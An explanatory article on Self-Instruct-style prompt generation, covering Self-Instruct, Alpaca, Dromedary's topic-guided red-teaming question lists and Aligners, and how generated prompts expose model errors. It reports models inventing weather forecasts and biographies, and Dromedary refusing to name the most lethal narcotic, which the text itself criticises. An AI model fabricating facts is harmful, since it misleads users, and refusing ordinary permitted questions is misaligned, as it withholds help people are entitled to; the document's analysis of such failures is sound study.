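# Self-Instruct-style prompt generation from topic lists, and what it shows about a model's errors

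## What is Self-Instruct-style prompt generation for?

Self-Instruct-style prompt generation is a way to produce tasks for language models in bulk. People supply a small set of seeds, which can be example tasks, a list of topics, or a type list (a list of kinds of question, such as "questions that require real-time information"). A language model, called the generator, then writes new instructions based on these seeds, often thousands of them. An instruction is a task stated in words, such as "rank these countries by their population". It may come with an input, which in this example is the list of countries. The prompt is the whole text that a model receives, including the instruction. The name comes from Self-Instruct, the method Wang, Kordi and colleagues used in *SELF-INSTRUCT* (2022) to generate about 52,000 instructions from 175 examples.

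Developers use the generated prompts either to train a model or to find out what it gets wrong. The model being trained or tested is called the target model, and it can be the same model that generated the prompts.

### Base models, fine-tuning and sampling

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but not necessarily at doing what someone asks. Given a request, it may well produce another request, because documents contain lists of requests. When Wang and colleagues gave plain instructions to GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, it mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive text and ran on without stopping. Newer base models have some of the same trouble. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*,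 Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) began their experiments on Meta's Llama family with instruction-trained versions because the base versions did not reliably keep to the required answer format.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To teach a model to follow instructions, developers collect pairs of an instruction and a good response, then adjust the model's internal numbers until it is likely to produce the response when given the instruction. The result is called an instruction-tuned model. Chat assistants are instruction-tuned models, usually with more stages of training. One such stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes answers that pass a check for correctness more likely.

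Users can also get useful work out of a base model without changing it, by writing several examples into the prompt and stopping where the next one belongs. A prompt might open with "Come up with a series of tasks", list eight numbered tasks, and end with "Task 9:". The most likely continuation is a ninth task. So a model that cannot follow instructions can still write them, which made the original method possible.

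A program generates text by drawing one token at a time according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, and at higher values, less likely tokens are chosen more often. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.7 when GPT-3 was writing instructions, because they wanted variety, and to 0 for testing.

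Randomness helps when generating prompts but complicates testing, because a model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that most people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

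A model learns from a training set, and a test set measures how well it performs. The two have to stay separate, or the test may only show that the model remembers the answers. Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's newer models out of one comparison because those models had probably already seen the test tasks. Most test sets pair each question with a reference answer, which counts as correct. A person, a simple program, or another language model then compares the model's answer with the reference answer.

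### Why have a machine write the instructions?

The most obvious reason to generate prompts with a model is that it saves human labor and money. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) counted the annotations used to build other assistants of the time. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-tuned model, used 77,000 from users and paid annotators, and the volunteer project OpenAssistant used 161,000. Their own assistant, Dromedary, needed fewer than 300 lines of human writing because a model generated the rest. Wang and colleagues paid about $600 in fees for their whole generated set.

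Human-written collections also lack variety. People need imagination to invent a task and expertise to solve it, and when they have to do both many times, they tend to repeat what they know. Researchers in particular wrote many classification exercises, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, but relatively few of the tasks people now give an assistant. A generator can produce a wider range of tasks, but it has biases too. Wang and colleagues warned that their method might mostly benefit kinds of task that were already common in the generator's training text.

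Another reason to generate prompts for testing is that nobody knows in advance where a model will go wrong. Developers typically discover the full range of failures only after release, when the public starts using the model. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, tried to find failures earlier by searching for odd behaviour in commercial models with machine-written prompts. Each round of the search typically used 360 prompts, a pace few teams of human writers could match.

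### Training tolerates mistakes that ruin a test

Machine-written tasks contain a lot of errors. *SELF-INSTRUCT* reports that one author checked 200 examples by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the response was acceptable in only 58%, and every part of the example was correct in 54%. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this material still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 0.068 to 0.399 on ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. InstructGPT, which was trained with human annotation, scored 0.408.

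A model can learn from a set in which nearly half the examples contain errors. Much of what GPT-3 lacked was the general pattern of reading a request, responding to it and stopping, and a response with a wrong fact in it still shows that pattern. The order in which models learn also helps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) draws on earlier research in which models picked up consistent patterns before they fitted individual mistakes. In that research, isolated slips, such as a single miscalculation, did little harm, but small amounts of faulty logic that spoiled every later step did a good deal.

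The errors still reduce performance. When Wang and colleagues replaced the responses in their set with ones from a stronger model, the resulting model did 10% better. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that accuracy in reinforcement learning on mathematics fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the training answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. The effect also depends on the model and the subject. Rahman and colleagues found that models from the Qwen family coped with wrong answers in mathematics and science, which were common in their earlier training. Qwen on graph puzzles and Llama on mathematics got worse once half the answers were wrong.

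The share of wrong answers in a training set is an incomplete guide to how much the set will harm a model. It doesn't distinguish scattered errors from those that form a pattern, and even a set with no wrong answers can teach a bad habit. Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, learned from about 250 examples that correctly rejected false claims about inventions, such as the claim behind "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" Murray and colleagues found that the model then denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because it had learned to say no to questions of that form.

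Every item in a test counts directly toward the score, so the effect of a bad item isn't averaged away. Human specialists reviewed the expert-level test introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), but it still has bad items. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of the test's physics questions found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%, and the missing marks would look like gaps in the physicist's knowledge.

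Wrong reference answers are a bigger problem for anyone looking for failures. Suppose a model takes 1,000 questions, of which 20 have wrong reference answers, and errs on 5% of the other 980. If it answers the 20 bad questions correctly, the grader will report 69 failures, of which 49 are real and 20 are false. Only 2% of the questions were bad, but 29% of the reported failures are the tester's errors rather than the model's. That share grows as the model improves, reaching about two thirds if the model errs on only 1% of the sound questions.

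Researchers who study training can make the same mistake. An earlier experiment had found that a model trained only on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on right answers, which suggested that correctness hardly mattered. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. With those removed, the drop in performance on the same mathematics test was 9%. Although the answers were training data, their labels had to be accurate because the experiment used them to measure how much correctness matters.

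### Presumed and measured failures

A presumed failure is a task that a generator was told to make hard, with no check that any model fails it. Suppose the generator writes "What will the weather be like in New York next week?" It is reasonable to expect models to fail on this question, since their training text ends before next week, but no model has been tested on it. Sun and colleagues produced questions this way, giving their generator a type list and asking for instructions that a model "can't answer, or will answer with the wrong facts".

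A presumption of this kind can be wrong in more than one way. A model with access to a search engine can look up the forecast, and a model without one can correctly reply that it has no way of knowing. Sun and colleagues printed some replies to a similar question, about that day's weather in New York. Three models made up a forecast, with highs of 18°C, 77°F and 68°F. A fourth, Vicuna, replied that it had no live information, and Dromedary gave the city's population. Even among models of the same period, whether the question "fools a language model" depended on the model.

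A measured failure is a task that a named model received and a grader marked wrong. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, "Is 5+8=13?" It replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Few people would have listed that question as a hard one. The researchers then asked the model a similar question, "Is 2+5=7?", 20 times, and it denied the sum every time.

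Measuring a failure doesn't establish its cause. Haiku's reply contains the right sum, so addition is very unlikely to be the problem. The wording also mattered. Haiku always answered "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" with a denial, but never did so for "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Other measured failures do look like trouble with arithmetic. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 random additions at each length from one digit to 100. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most of the models made a noticeable number of mistakes by 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better.

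A measured failure can also rest on little evidence. In one case in *Semantic Deception* (2025), OpenAI's o3 correctly decoded a disguised question as 34825 + 6071 but answered 9496 instead of 40896. That was a single try, and another might have gone differently. Kelly and colleagues built their test from measured failures, and they kept a starting question if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so one error in 20 answers was enough. A report of a measured failure therefore needs to include which model was tested, the wording of the question, the number of tries, and whether the model had tools. The result can also become outdated, because the next version of the model may get the question right.

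Some questions fit neither description because they have no correct answer. Sun and colleagues' list of question types includes personal preference, with the example "What is your favorite book and why?" Anyone can look up next week's weather once the week is over, but there is no reference answer for checking a model's reply about its favourite book. The reviewers' rules in *Humanity's Last Exam* exclude such questions by requiring an "objectively correct, univocal answer". The rules also state that a question is not necessarily good just because it stumps models.

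A tester could still grade parts of the reply, for example whether the model invents a childhood spent reading Tolstoy. But somebody has to choose the standard for the model's conduct, and two testers might choose differently. The same question causes no difficulty in training, because the developer decides what a good reply looks like and trains the model to give it. Sun and colleagues did this with 16 written principles, one of which tells the assistant to admit when it does not know.

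## How does Self-Instruct grow thousands of tasks from 175 examples?

Self-Instruct is a loop. A program takes a few tasks from a pool and shows them to the generator, which continues the list with new tasks. Simple filters discard some of these, and the program adds the rest to the pool, where they can serve as examples in later rounds. Wang and colleagues ran this loop on GPT-3 in late 2022 and got about 300 instructions for every task they started with.

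The researchers and their labmates wrote the 175 seeds themselves, without consulting existing collections. They aimed for tasks a person might want a language model to do, such as turning down a job offer by email or suggesting exercises to do at home. Each seed has one instruction and one instance, which consists of an input (if the task needs one) and an output that completes the task. Twenty-five of the seeds are classification tasks, where the answer has to come from a short list of labels.

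### Writing the instructions

In each round, the program draws eight instructions at random, six from the human-written seeds and two from the tasks GPT-3 produced in earlier rounds, and puts them in a numbered list. GPT-3 continues the list from "Task 9:" until it produces a blank line, reaches the 1,024-token limit or gets to "Task 16". Each call therefore yields at most seven new instructions.

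The two machine-written examples add variety because they can include kinds of task that nobody on the team thought of. Keeping six human-written examples in every prompt matters more as the pool grows. If the program drew all eight from the whole pool, by the end only about one prompt in 40 would contain a human-written task, and the rest would give GPT-3 only its own earlier tasks to imitate.

### Filling in the inputs and outputs

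An instruction such as "Sort the given list" is only part of a training example, which also needs a list and the sorted result. To get these, the program showed GPT-3 several complete seed examples followed by the new instruction, and GPT-3 wrote the input and then the output.

This input-first order worked badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a grammatical sentence. Most sentences in its training text are grammatical, and a model that writes the input before the answer will tend to produce the most common kind of input. Fine-tuning on such examples could teach a model to answer "no error" for every sentence.

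Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification tasks. GPT-3 first wrote the possible labels and then an input to fit each one, so both "error" and "no error" got examples. But this order can produce mislabeled examples, because the input may not match its label. For instance, GPT-3 might write a correct sentence for the label "error".

The order depends on whether an instruction is a classification task, so the program first uses GPT-3 to check each new instruction. The prompt for this check contains 31 seed instructions, 12 labeled "Yes" and 19 labeled "No", and GPT-3 labels the new one.

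### The filters and ROUGE-L

The filters are rules that a program can apply without anyone reading the tasks, and none of them checks whether an answer is right. They remove instructions that are very long or very short, and instructions that mention an image, a picture or a graph, since GPT-3 could handle only text. They also remove duplicate instances, instances that give different outputs for the same input, and outputs that merely repeat the input.

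Another filter limits repetition by adding a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.7 against every instruction already there. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced ROUGE-L and several related measures to grade computer-written summaries by their overlap with human-written ones.

The score depends on the longest common subsequence of the two texts. This is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, although other words may come in between. Let L be the number of words in that series, m the number of words in the new instruction and n the number in the existing one. Then:

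- precision = L / m
- recall = L / n
- ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about a dog", and GPT-3 generates "Write a short poem about a cat". The two share "write a poem about a", so L is 5. The new instruction has seven words and the old one has six, so precision is 5/7, recall is 5/6 and the score is 10/13, or 0.77. The filter therefore rejects the new instruction.

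That is probably the right decision, but the filter compares wording, not meaning. "Compose some verses on canines" asks for much the same thing as the first instruction but shares no words with it, so it scores 0 and passes. "Write a poem about a dog that lives on a small farm" contains the whole original instruction, but it has 12 words, so it scores 12/18, or 0.67, and also passes. The filter can also reject tasks that test different abilities. "Translate this sentence into French" and "Translate this sentence into German" score 0.8, so the pool can hold only one of them, although a model could easily be good at one and bad at the other.

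The final total of 52,445 is therefore the number of differently worded instructions. Generators tend to repeat ideas in new words, so the number of different tasks is smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

### What the loop produced

The 52,445 instructions came with 82,439 instances. About 22% of the instructions were classification tasks, and 44% of the instances had no separate input. The average instruction had 16 words and the average output had 19. The tasks ranged from finding the zip code for an address to writing a letter from a cat to its owner.

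The audit described earlier found far more errors in the outputs than in the instructions. The inputs fell in between, with 79% suiting the instruction. Every part was right in 54% of the examples, but the audit covered only 200, so that figure has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way.

The larger uncertainty is that a single author did all the labelling. A second rater would have shown how far the percentages depend on one person's standards, and the published examples suggest that those standards were fairly generous. One output that passed explains how to tie shoelaces by wrapping the lace around the shoe several times. The labeller also accepted "What is your salary?" as a valid instruction, although a language model has no salary, but rejected the output for it, a few lines of code that look up a salary nobody has entered.

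Some of the errors may have started with the human examples. Each time GPT-3 filled in a task by the input-first method, its prompt included a seed task that asks for all the country names in a paragraph about a James Bond novel. The answer supplied with that task wrongly includes "English", "German" and "Chinese".

### Two tests of the tuned model

Wang and colleagues then spent $338 fine-tuning GPT-3 on the whole set. They varied the layout of the examples, for instance by putting "Task:" before only some instructions, so that the model wouldn't depend on one format.

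In the first test, on 119 unfamiliar tasks, tuning brought GPT-3 close to InstructGPT. The researchers used 100 instances of each task, taken from Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI), a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions. With ROUGE-L scores multiplied by 100, as is usual in papers, GPT-3 scored 6.8 before tuning and 39.9 after it. InstructGPT-001, the earliest of three InstructGPT versions in the study, scored 40.8, and GPT-3 tuned on 50,000 examples from the human-written set used to train an earlier model, T0, scored 37.9. Training on SuperNI's own training tasks gave a higher score than any of these, 49.5, and adding the generated set raised it to 51.6.

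The jump from 6.8 to 39.9 is less impressive than it looks, because ROUGE-L scores drop sharply when a model keeps writing after its answer, and much of the gain could have come from learning to stop. For example, if the reference answer is the single word "positive" and a model writes "positive" followed by 30 words of unrelated text, the longest common subsequence is one word and the two lengths are 1 and 31. The score is then 2/32, or about 6 out of 100, which is close to GPT-3's 6.8 even though the model's answer was correct.

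Wang (2025), the first author of Self-Instruct, argues in the dissertation *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* that ROUGE-L is a fair guide to a model's overall performance and agrees well with human ratings. Wang makes an exception for tasks such as correcting errors, where a model can get a high score by copying the input unchanged.

The second test used human raters. Some of the researchers wrote 252 new instructions for everyday uses such as email, social media and programming, each with a reference answer. Two of them then rated the models' responses separately, using standards they had agreed on beforehand. They saw the responses in random order, without the models' names. The ratings had four levels, with the following numbers of responses at each.

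| Model | Satisfying | Minor flaws | Significant errors | Irrelevant or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 0 | 1 | 64 | 187 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 44 | 31 | 59 | 118 |
| GPT-3 tuned on SuperNI | 74 | 30 | 80 | 68 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data | 112 | 49 | 66 | 25 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 128 | 45 | 61 | 18 |
| InstructGPT-002 | 168 | 40 | 34 | 10 |
| InstructGPT-003 | 192 | 30 | 28 | 2 |

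If responses with minor flaws count as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model succeeded on 64% of the instructions and InstructGPT-001 on 69%. The table gives one rater's results, and the other's showed the same trends. The two raters' agreement on the four levels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the levels were reduced to acceptable or not, kappa rose to 0.75.

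The comparison with InstructGPT-001 is reasonably fair, but the one with T0 and SuperNI data is less fair because the same research group wrote both the seeds and the test, with similar uses in mind. The average ROUGE-L score between a seed and its closest match was 0.34 among the 252 test instructions and 0.21 in SuperNI.

An experiment with smaller training sets shows how much this may have mattered. GPT-3 tuned on the 175 seeds alone gave satisfying responses to 31% of the test instructions, slightly more than the 29% it reached after training on 50,000 SuperNI examples. Training on the full generated set raised the figure by about 13 percentage points, to 44%, and 16,000 instructions were enough for most of that gain.

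InstructGPT-003's better answers to the same instructions added another 10 points, bringing the figure to 54%. That gain was nearly as large as the one from generating 52,000 tasks.

### Alpaca and the change to imitation

In *Alpaca* (March 2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford kept the 175 seeds but replaced GPT-3 with the stronger text-davinci-003, OpenAI's name for InstructGPT-003. The model wrote 52,000 instructions and their outputs for less than $500. The group then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small base model from Meta, on the results in three hours for less than $100.

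The new generator also simplified the procedure. The earlier team had to show GPT-3 what they wanted through examples, but text-davinci-003 could follow directions, so the Alpaca prompt listed the requirements for a good set of tasks. According to the notes Stanford published with the code, the generator produced 20 instructions per call, each with a single instance. Alpaca dropped the separate treatment of classification tasks.

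Telling the generator what to write took a small change to the prompt but made the method much easier to control. If a generator can follow written requirements, the prompt can specify a topic or a kind of question.

Changing the generator also changed what the method does. In the original experiment, GPT-3 learned from its own output, and only the seeds and a few rules came from outside. Researchers call this self-training, and it works by making better use of abilities the model already has. Alpaca was a LLaMA model trained on the output of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already improved with a large amount of human annotation, so Alpaca was indirectly imitating the work of OpenAI's annotators. This is usually called distillation, and it can give a model abilities it did not have. It can also raise legal questions. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing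 models, which was one reason Stanford allowed only academic use of Alpaca.

Alpaca seemed to imitate text-davinci-003 well. In a blind comparison using inputs from the 252-task test, five of the student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the larger model's 89 times. But raters who compare two answers may well reward fluency and layout, which are easier to copy than knowledge. Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca often made up facts, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam, the capital until 1974, as the capital of Tanzania. It also picked up text-davinci-003's habit of giving short answers.

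Alpaca did worse in later tests, and the original Self-Instruct data did worse still. Wang describes an experiment in which LLaMA models were each trained on one instruction set, and GPT-4 judged their answers against those of text-davinci-003. The 7B model trained on Alpaca's data won 21.4% of the comparisons, far below the near tie in the Stanford test. It won 4.0% when trained on the original Self-Instruct data and 57.3% when trained on GPT4-Alpaca, a set whose answers came from GPT-4.

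Part of that gap reflects the judge's preferences. Across the training sets, a model's win rate correlated strongly (0.96) with the number of different words in its answers, and Self-Instruct's outputs are very short. But on a test of truthfulness, too, LLaMA 7B did worse with Self-Instruct data. It gave truthful and informative answers to 26.2% of the questions before tuning, 22.4% after training on Self-Instruct data and 33.5% after training on Alpaca's. Training on Self-Instruct data also lowered LLaMA's scores on most of the other tests. The dissertation suggests that the weaker generator is the cause. That is likely, but the two sets also came from different prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the generator's effect.

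LLaMA was a stronger base model than GPT-3 in several respects, which may explain why the same data helped GPT-3 but harmed LLaMA. GPT-3 was learning from examples at its own level. Many of the wrong answers in the data were to tasks that LLaMA might have got right without this training.

### The method in current training

Developers still use models to write instructions from seeds, but this is now one step among many. In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on training models after the base stage, Lambert lists model-written material at every point of the process: prompts, answers, judgements of which answer is better, and checks on whether an answer is correct. Lambert says synthetic instruction data "has largely won" because a strong model writes better answers than most people do at that scale. Models can also grade tests cheaply, but according to the lecture, test sets and their reference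 answers still depend on people.

The sets have also grown, more in the amount of text per task than in the number of tasks. By Lambert's estimates, Alpaca had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens of text. Tülu 3, from 2024, had about a million prompts and 500 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set for training models to reason, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. That is roughly 190 tokens per prompt in Alpaca, 500 in Tülu 3 and more than 8,000 in OpenThoughts 3, where the answers include long stretches of working. The effort has gone into the answers, which were the weak part of the original Self-Instruct set.

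Lambert also argues that synthetic data only became useful in this kind of training once models as capable as GPT-4 arrived, and that even GPT-3.5 was too unreliable to produce it. In the Self-Instruct experiments, GPT-3, a much weaker model, improved a great deal when trained on its own output, which seems to contradict this. But it may have gained mostly by learning to respond and then stop. The LLaMA results support Lambert's view for any gains beyond that.

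The developer of the strongest model has no better model to imitate. Some developers have gone back to having a model learn from itself, with extra help. In one version that Lambert describes, a judge reads the model's attempt at a task and inserts a hint where it finds a mistake. The model then trains to produce the same output without the hint. The coding company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model this way. The hint adds information from outside the model's own attempt, which the original Self-Instruct loop could not do once it was running.

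The 175 seeds were one research group's idea of what people might ask. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts instead with questions from real users. The pipeline turns these questions into templates, then uses the templates to generate enough instruction data to replace ordinary documents in the first stage of training, so that a model learns from instructions and answers from the beginning.

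## How do topic and type lists steer prompts towards likely errors?

The 175 Self-Instruct seeds show a generator what a task looks like but give a developer little control over the topic of the next one. Sun and colleagues added that control in May 2023, when they built the assistant Dromedary from LLaMA-65b. They listed 20 types of question they expected a model to get wrong. LLaMA then generated topics for each type and wrote questions from the pairs of type and topic.

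The group called this Topic-Guided Red-Teaming Self-Instruct. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, but here nobody graded a model's answers to see whether the attack had worked.

### From a question type to a question

The procedure uses two prompts. The first instructs the generator to list ten topics for one question type. Each topic must be a noun phrase of at most three words that starts with a capital letter and is closely related to the type. The generator is also told not to repeat words, and a program removes duplicate topics afterwards.

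The second prompt lists 20 sampled topics with their question types, as hints. It asks for 20 instructions that a machine learning model "can't answer, or will answer with the wrong facts". Each must be one short English sentence, either a question or a command. The instructions should vary in wording and in the kind of task, including open-ended writing, classification and editing.

In an invented example, the first prompt might turn "Questions that require legal expertise" into "Copyright", "Tenancy deposits" and eight other topics. "Copyright" then appears in the second prompt among 19 other hints, and the generator might write "How long does copyright last for an anonymous novel published in Mexico?" A model could easily get that wrong by giving the rule for another country. But the generator might just as well write "What does copyright protect?", which also obeys all the rules and which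 almost any model can answer.

Only one phrase in the two prompts mentions failure. The first prompt doesn't ask for anything hard, and the second doesn't name the model that should fail or give examples of wrong answers. Most of the steering towards likely errors therefore comes from the list of types.

The format also limits which kinds of error the questions can reveal. Each call could produce at most 384 tokens, or about 19 for each of the 20 instructions. A model may also make mistakes on a long contract or a calculation with many steps, but such tasks don't fit in one short sentence.

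### The 20 types

For each type, Sun and colleagues wrote one seed made up of the type, a topic and a finished question. The types can be sorted by why a model might fail, though their list does not group them.

| Why a model might fail | Question types | One of the seed questions |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes over time or comes after training | Current events, future events, organizational structures | Who won the recent world cup? |
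| The answer depends on live information | Real-time information, transportation networks | What is the weather like in New York? |
| The question leaves out the user's circumstances | Personal context, situational context, cultural context | What is the best diet for me? |
| The subject needs specialist knowledge | Legal expertise, cultural nuances | What are the unspoken rules of gift-giving in Japan? |
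| The person is obscure | Information about a random person | What is the publication record of Zhiqing Sun? |
| There is no single right answer | Personal preference, personal beliefs or values, moral and ethical dilemmas | What is the most important thing in life? |
| The model may not know a general fact | Science, geography, famous people, technology, history, art | What is the chemical formula of water? |

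Some types could go in more than one row. For example, the seed for transportation networks is a question about the fastest way from London to Paris, and the answer stays much the same on most days but changes during a strike.

The six types in the last row differ from the others. Their seeds include questions about where the Great Barrier Reef is, who painted *The Starry Night* and what Lady Gaga's birth name is, all of which a capable model of 2023 could be expected to answer. A type like "scientific knowledge" specifies a question's subject but not its difficulty, so it covers both the formula of water and problems that no scientist has solved.

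The rows also differ in what a good reply looks like. A model should answer the question about water, ask for more details before recommending a diet, and admit that it doesn't know an obscure person's publications unless it can look them up. An overall error rate for the 20 types would therefore mix invented facts with failures to ask for details. A model that refused everything would look good on some types and bad on others.

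### The model answers its own questions

The topic-guided procedure produced 99,121 prompts, an average of about 5,000 per type. Ordinary Self-Instruct, following the Alpaca recipe, supplied another 267,597.

LLaMA then answered both sets. To get good answers from a base model, Sun and colleagues put about 1,800 tokens in front of each question, made up of their 16 written principles and five example conversations. In the examples, the assistant first writes a line of "internal thoughts" naming the principles that apply, and then replies. One example asks who is president of the United States in 2025. In its thoughts, the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and chooses the principles on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge. It then replies that it can't know and recommends checking a current source.

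After filtering out low-quality responses, the group kept 67,250 topic-guided question-answer pairs (68%) and 191,628 ordinary ones (72%). They fine-tuned LLaMA on these pairs with the principles and thoughts removed, so that it learned to reply this way without the long prompt.

The slightly lower rate for topic-guided questions could mean that they were harder to answer well. This is weak evidence, though, because the questions had no reference answers and the filter couldn't identify correct replies. The filter also had little effect on the final model. The first version of Dromedary gave very short answers, so the group prompted it for longer ones and trained LLaMA again on 358,777 of those. That is about 100,000 more than the filter had kept, so the new training set must have included most of the questions it had removed, with new answers.

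A more basic limit of this kind of training is that if LLaMA really can't answer a question, it can't write a correct answer to learn from either. The principles can lead it to admit ignorance, ask for details or present both sides of a dispute, so the topic-guided questions can teach it to respond better, but they can't teach it facts it doesn't know.

The model's behavior was also uneven. The paper illustrates the ethics principle with an example in which the model refuses to say which narcotic is the most lethal, on the grounds that narcotics are illegal. A health website would answer that question, and refusing to answer might put someone at risk.

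### Dromedary's results

Sun and colleagues tested Dromedary on TruthfulQA, a set of questions in 38 categories designed to draw out false answers. Models trained to grade answers scored those written out in full as follows.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% |
| Alpaca, rebuilt on LLaMA-65b | 47% | 47% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 59% |
| Dromedary, before the longer answers | 74% | 57% |
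| Dromedary, final | 72% | 61% |
| Vicuna-13b | 84% | 84% |

Vicuna, which did best, was a much smaller model trained on conversations that users had had with ChatGPT.

In the multiple-choice version, Dromedary chose the right answer 69% of the time, a record score and well above GPT-4's. The comparison with GPT-4 is shaky because Sun and colleagues asked Dromedary whether each option was true or false and ranked the options by its replies, while OpenAI had not published how it ranked them for GPT-4. A different ranking method can change the score even if the model stays the same.

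In another test, HHH Eval, the model picks the more helpful, honest or harmless answer from each of about 200 pairs. Dromedary did better than LLaMA and Alpaca, especially on harmlessness, and slightly worse than ChatGPT. When GPT-4 judged answers to a set of chatbot questions, Dromedary did well on mathematics and coding but worse than ChatGPT and Vicuna on knowledge and common sense. The paper attributes this to how well the answers were organized.

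None of these results shows what the topic-guided questions contributed. Dromedary and the rebuilt Alpaca learned from different questions, but their answers also came from different sources, and only Dromedary's came from a prompt with the 16 principles. Both versions of Dromedary learned from topic-guided questions, so comparing them can't show the effect of those questions. A fair test would train another Dromedary with the 67,250 topic-guided pairs replaced by the same number of ordinary ones. The main evaluation includes no such model, so all of Dromedary's gains could have come from the principles.

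### What happened when the list was dropped

The group soon stopped using the type list. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) described a successor, Dromedary-2, trained on 150,000 prompts from existing collections. Most were opening questions from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Dromedary-2 answered 98% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, and 84% both truthfully and informatively.

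Part of that improvement came from a new stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model scored answers against written principles. But most of it came before that stage, when Dromedary-2 already scored 89% and 75%, compared with 72% and 61% for the first Dromedary. A type list is therefore not necessary for a high score on this test. It is unknown whether the list helped the first Dromedary, because Dromedary-2 also had a stronger base model and better example conversations.

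SALMON gives one hint that purpose-made questions help. In a side experiment, the researchers trained a base model with principles about harmlessness, and its score on the harmlessness part of HHH Eval rose from 91% to 93%. ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat both scored 95%. Sun and colleagues suggested that those models might have trained on specially designed red-teaming questions, while theirs had used ordinary ones. But this part of the test has only about 50 comparisons, so the gap between 93% and 95% amounts to roughly one answer.

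### A list for rude and unfair answers

*Aligners* (Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reused the design but rewrote part of the list to get questions that might draw uncaring, rude or biased answers. It kept several seeds, including those about the best diet and a car that breaks down on a deserted highway. The new types covered giving advice, understanding discrimination and providing emotional support. One new seed asks how to deal with a friend who has just been diagnosed with cancer.

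Ngweta and colleagues' generator, the base model Falcon-40B, also wrote a bad answer to each question, a criticism of that answer and a corrected version. It worked from five examples. In one, the assistant swears at someone who asks for the fastest route from Boston to New York. The researchers generated a little over 100,000 sets of question, bad answer and corrected answer for each of three aims: ethics, factual accuracy and helpfulness.

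This gave every question a wrong answer, which the Dromedary pipeline had lacked. But Falcon wrote the bad answers on request, by imitating examples of bad behaviour. They show what a poor reply might look like, but they can't be used to estimate how often a model would give one to an ordinary user.

The data was still useful for training. Ngweta and colleagues used it to train small models, called aligners, that rewrite another model's answers. They tested these on BeaverTails, a separate set of 700 safety questions, using the four categories of harm closest to their aims. GPT-4 rated the best aligner's rewrites of answers from the base model Llama-2-70B above the answers of Meta's own chat version 71.5% of the time.

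The aligners were less effective on the other ten categories, which their training was not designed to cover. The best aligner won only 39% of comparisons with a rewriting model that another group had trained on data from people and GPT-4. That model was also larger, so its better data may explain only part of the difference.

### Did the questions defeat any model?

The topic-guided questions are presumed to cause model errors, but this has not been measured directly. Other pipelines grade a model's answers, while the only evidence for the 2023 list is indirect and mixed.

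The type list changed what kind of question the generator wrote. Some of the evidence comes from the principles that LLaMA chose when it answered. On the ordinary Self-Instruct questions, it often chose the principles on reasoning, working step by step and being creative. On the topic-guided questions, it relied more on the principle of giving balanced views of controversial subjects and the principle of reciting knowledge, under which the assistant repeats relevant passages from sources such as Wikipedia.

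For questions that a model can't answer, though, other principles should have stood out, such as the ones on admitting ignorance, lacking real-time information and having dated knowledge. Many of the questions may have been as easy as the seed about water, or LLaMA may have treated questions it couldn't answer as ones it could. In one of the paper's hand-picked examples, the user asks for startups founded by former Google, Amazon and Facebook engineers. The model chooses the recitation principle and then lists Amazon Web Services and A9.com, which were both Amazon's own businesses.

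Two published failures of the finished Dromedary also point to misjudgement. It answered the question about New York's weather with facts about the city. It answered "Who is Zhiqing Sun?" by describing a professor in Santa Cruz, born in 1966, although Sun is the paper's first author and was at Carnegie Mellon University. LLaMA, Alpaca and text-davinci-003 also invented careers for him, while Vicuna replied that it knew of no prominent person by that name.

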